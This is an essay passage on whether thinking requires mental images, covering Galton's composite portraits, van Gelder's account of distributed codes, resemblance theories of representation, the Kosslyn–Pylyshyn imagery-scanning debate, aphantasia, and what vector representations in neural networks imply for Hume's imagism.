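A better decoder could first subtract the average of a large collection of faces from the portraits and the composite, which removes most of what all faces have in common. If it also had a copy of every possible portrait, and no portrait were a weighted sum of others, it could calculate exactly which ones went into a noise-free composite. A composite that looks blurred may therefore still contain the information needed to identify its members.

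The composite also has a binding problem. If one of two men has a beard and the other wears glasses, their composite has a faint beard and faint glasses. The composite of a man with both and a man with neither could look the same. An average doesn't show how much the members vary, unless the code has separate features for variation.

Composite images make a poor general theory of concepts because they require examples that can be aligned. Galton could align faces by their eyes, but an average of triangles of all shapes and orientations is a blur without three sides. In a network, training can set the directions, so triangles that look very different may still share a component for "triangle".

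A network can also represent a whole class without averaging its members. For example, one vector b could define the class of villages as all the entities whose vectors have a dot product with b above some threshold. The vector has d numbers whether there are ten villages or a million, and it applies to villages the network hasn't encountered before. This is closer to Hume's habit than to Galton's composite, since b doesn't have to resemble any village and only determines which entities count as villages. Some classes, like those of the tennis players and golfers who shared the same four names, require a nonlinear step before a single threshold can define them.

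### Many contents in the same space

Van Gelder argues in his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), that superposition is the essence of distributed codes. He uses the word more broadly than researchers who study features in language models. He calls a code superposed if it represents several contents over the same space, so that a single state represents all of them at once, whether or not the contents outnumber the dimensions. A weight matrix that stores thousands of facts fits this definition well, because each fact changes many weights and each weight helps to store many facts.

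In an ordinary photograph, each part of the surface represents a different part of the scene, and in a written sentence each word has its own place. Van Gelder concludes that distributed codes are essentially incompatible with both the imagistic and the symbolic codes that cognitive science usually describes. He thinks people often miss this because they tend to assume that representations share certain properties with their contents. Hume seems to make this assumption in his three arguments.

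The conclusion depends heavily on the words "usually describes". Galton's composite represents several faces over the same area, so it seems to fit van Gelder's definition of a distributed code, yet it still looks like a face. McCoy and colleagues found a sum of filler-role pairs in GPT-OSS that they could edit one word at a time. This sum comes close to being a symbolic code if symbols only have to be parts that one can change independently, but it isn't one if symbols must have separate places. A vector can therefore be distributed and still have some properties of a picture or a sentence.

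### What makes a representation about its object

Bertrand Russell held that mental images represent things by resembling them. One objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that resemblance works in both directions and representation doesn't. A lion named Leo resembles photographs of him but doesn't represent them. Two photographs of Leo also resemble each other more than either resembles Leo, but they represent Leo and not each other.

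Fodor objects that an image resembles too many things. A mental image of John, who is tall and fat, resembles John, a fat man, a tall man, a human being and a physical object. Something besides the image must determine which of these it represents. Fodor thought a description in an inner language does this, so images depend on something like language for their meaning rather than the reverse.

The first objection does not apply to vectors in a network, because nobody claims that a vector represents something by resembling it. A vector is about Ann if mentions of Ann produce it and later layers use it to answer questions about her. This relation has a direction, because text about Ann causes the vector and the vector causes the answers.

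Neural network representations don't fully avoid Fodor's objection that an image can be interpreted in more than one way. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, might stand for the bridge as a whole or for a frequent combination of attributes. Researchers can rule out some interpretations by changing the latent and observing which of the model's answers change, but this can't distinguish two interpretations that predict the same answers to every question.

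### Relations among representations

An imagist can drop the claim that each image resembles its object and say instead that the images as a group preserve the relations among the objects. Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman called this a second-order isomorphism in 1970. They asked people to judge how similar the shapes of American states were, once from the outlines and once from the names alone. The two sets of judgements largely agreed. This suggests that whatever represents Colorado in the mind is more similar to whatever represents Wyoming than to whatever represents Florida, but it doesn't imply that any of these representations has the shape of the state it represents.

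Trained networks have many structures of this kind. The directions for the months in the network that Prieto and colleagues trained form a circle, and the vectors for places in Llama 2 contain approximate coordinates. Resemblance of this sort doesn't require shared parts either. Hume noted that blue and green resemble each other more than blue and scarlet do, although the colours are simple and share no parts. Similarly, the directions for blue and green can have an overlap of 0.6 even if the code has no separate feature that both colours share.

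Second-order isomorphism is probably the best point of agreement between imagism and the research on networks, but it doesn't determine what any single vector represents. A mirror image of a map preserves every distance, so distances alone don't determine which direction is east and which is west. Hinton's English and Italian family trees have the same structure, so the relations within them don't determine which vector represents an English person and which represents the Italian counterpart. In his network, the connections from the input units determine this. In people, it presumably depends on contact with the things themselves or with other people's words for them.

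### Scanning an imaginary island

Psychologists have tested whether mental images have a spatial format by measuring how long people take to use them. For *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser (1978) had eleven students memorise a map of a fictional island with seven locations, including a hut, a well and a lake. The students redrew the map from memory until they placed every location within 0.64 centimetres of its correct position.

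They then pictured the map, focused on one location and heard a second word. If the word named another object on the map, they had to imagine a black speck flying there in a straight line and press a button when it arrived. The 21 pairs of locations were all different distances apart. The average time rose in proportion to the distance on the map, with a correlation of 0.97. Another eleven students focused on a location in the same way but only had to decide as quickly as possible whether the second object was on the map. They answered faster, and the correlation between their times and distance was 0.09.

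Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that images preserve distances and that people scan across them. They claimed only that images encode distance in the same way as the representations people have when they see, not that anything in the brain is as wide as the map. An earlier experiment in the same paper tested whether people simply go through a list of objects. People took longer to scan greater distances across an imagined row of letters, even when the number of letters in between was the same.

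Zenon Pylyshyn argues instead, in *Mental imagery* (Pylyshyn, 2002), that such instructions invite people to simulate what would happen if they looked at a real map. They know that it takes longer to look across a greater distance, so they take longer to press the button. He compares this to a box that sends out long and short pulses in a regular pattern. The pulses are English words in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", so studying it reveals nothing about how the box is built.

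Beliefs can change scanning times, which is one kind of evidence for Pylyshyn. In experiments from 1979, people took longer to scan a distance marked as 80 miles than one marked as 20 miles, although both were equally long on the map. If a fixed inner space determined the times, the labels should have made no difference.

The results from the 1978 control group fit both explanations equally well. Distance might matter only when people use their images, or only when the experimenter asks for a simulation. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that such background knowledge can't explain all the findings and that it is unclear what theory Pylyshyn proposes instead. Pylyshyn partly concedes this. His "null hypothesis" is that thinking with images uses the same kind of representation as other thinking, though he adds that he doesn't believe this in his "heart of hearts". He argues that nobody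 has said clearly how images differ.

Borst and Kosslyn (2008) later found that scanning rates in imagery tasks were highly correlated with scanning rates in perceptual tasks. This is good evidence that imagery and perception have something in common, but weaker evidence for inner pictures, because perception might use representations that are more like descriptions.

Most cognitive scientists now accept that the scanning effect is real, but they still disagree about the format behind it. John Anderson argued in 1978 that behavioural experiments could never settle the question, because either format can fit the data if paired with suitable processes. Researchers who study networks have an advantage because they can change the representation directly. For example, when Prieto and colleagues removed the coordinates from their network's vectors for cities, most of its answers were wrong.

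Even this network doesn't fully fit either side of the debate. Distances between its vectors can correspond to distances between cities, as in a map. But the network doesn't have to pass through the places between two cities, and it performs the same number of steps whether they are close together or far apart. A spatial code therefore produces a scanning effect only if a process moves across the space step by step.

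### People without mental images

Galton reported in 1880 that some people had little or no visual imagery. Adam Zeman and colleagues named the condition aphantasia in 2015. People with aphantasia can recognise their friends, think about them when they are away and answer many questions about how things look.

This evidence starts with self-reports, so some people who say they have no mental images might have them but describe them differently. Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson tested this in 2018. When each eye sees a different pattern, people usually perceive only one at a time, and most are more likely to see the one they have just imagined. In people with aphantasia, imagining a pattern had no such effect on average. In 2021, Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues reported that people with aphantasia drew rooms from memory with fewer objects and less colour than others did, but placed the objects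 about as accurately.

These results are a serious problem for the claim that conscious thought always consists of images. A defender could say that people with aphantasia think in imagined sounds, such as the sound of the word "Paris", but this abandons the original idea, because the image is of a word rather than of the city or an example of a city. The results are less of a problem for Barsalou and Prinz, whose theories allow unconscious sensory processes. The results fit best with the modest version, on which imagery is useful for some tasks, such as remembering colours and details, and other formats can handle many of the others.

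Language models can solve some puzzles that seem to require imagery. An example of such a puzzle is to turn the letter D on its back, put it on top of a J, and say what the result looks like (an umbrella). In 2025, Morgan McCarty and Jorge Morales gave language models new puzzles of this kind as text, and the best models scored higher than the average person in their study. Good performance on such puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a system uses pictures. The models might still use them, because a model could form an internal spatial code that no one has looked for.

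### From networks to people

Many results about networks concern what vectors can do, and it doesn't follow that people think this way. Language models learn mostly from text, whereas children learn by seeing and touching things, which may favour codes closer to perception. Brains and transformers also process information very differently. Concept cells suggest that the brain uses sparse distributed codes for familiar people and places, but recordings from single cells don't show whether thinking of a person also requires an image.

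The results also do not show what thinking feels like. Several versions of imagism are about conscious experience, and no measurement of a network's capacity or geometry indicates whether it experiences anything. An imagist could accept that the brain stores everything in distributed codes and still hold that thinking begins only when these codes produce an image in conscious experience.

Neural networks weaken one argument for imagism. After setting out his theory of general terms, Hume admitted that he placed his "chief confidence" in having shown that the usual explanation of general ideas was impossible. He wrote that some new system was necessary and that "there plainly is none beside what I have propos'd". But a network can use a vector that applies to all triangles without forming an image of one, so there is at least one other system. Imagists can no longer argue that nothing else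 would work, so they need direct evidence that people think in images.
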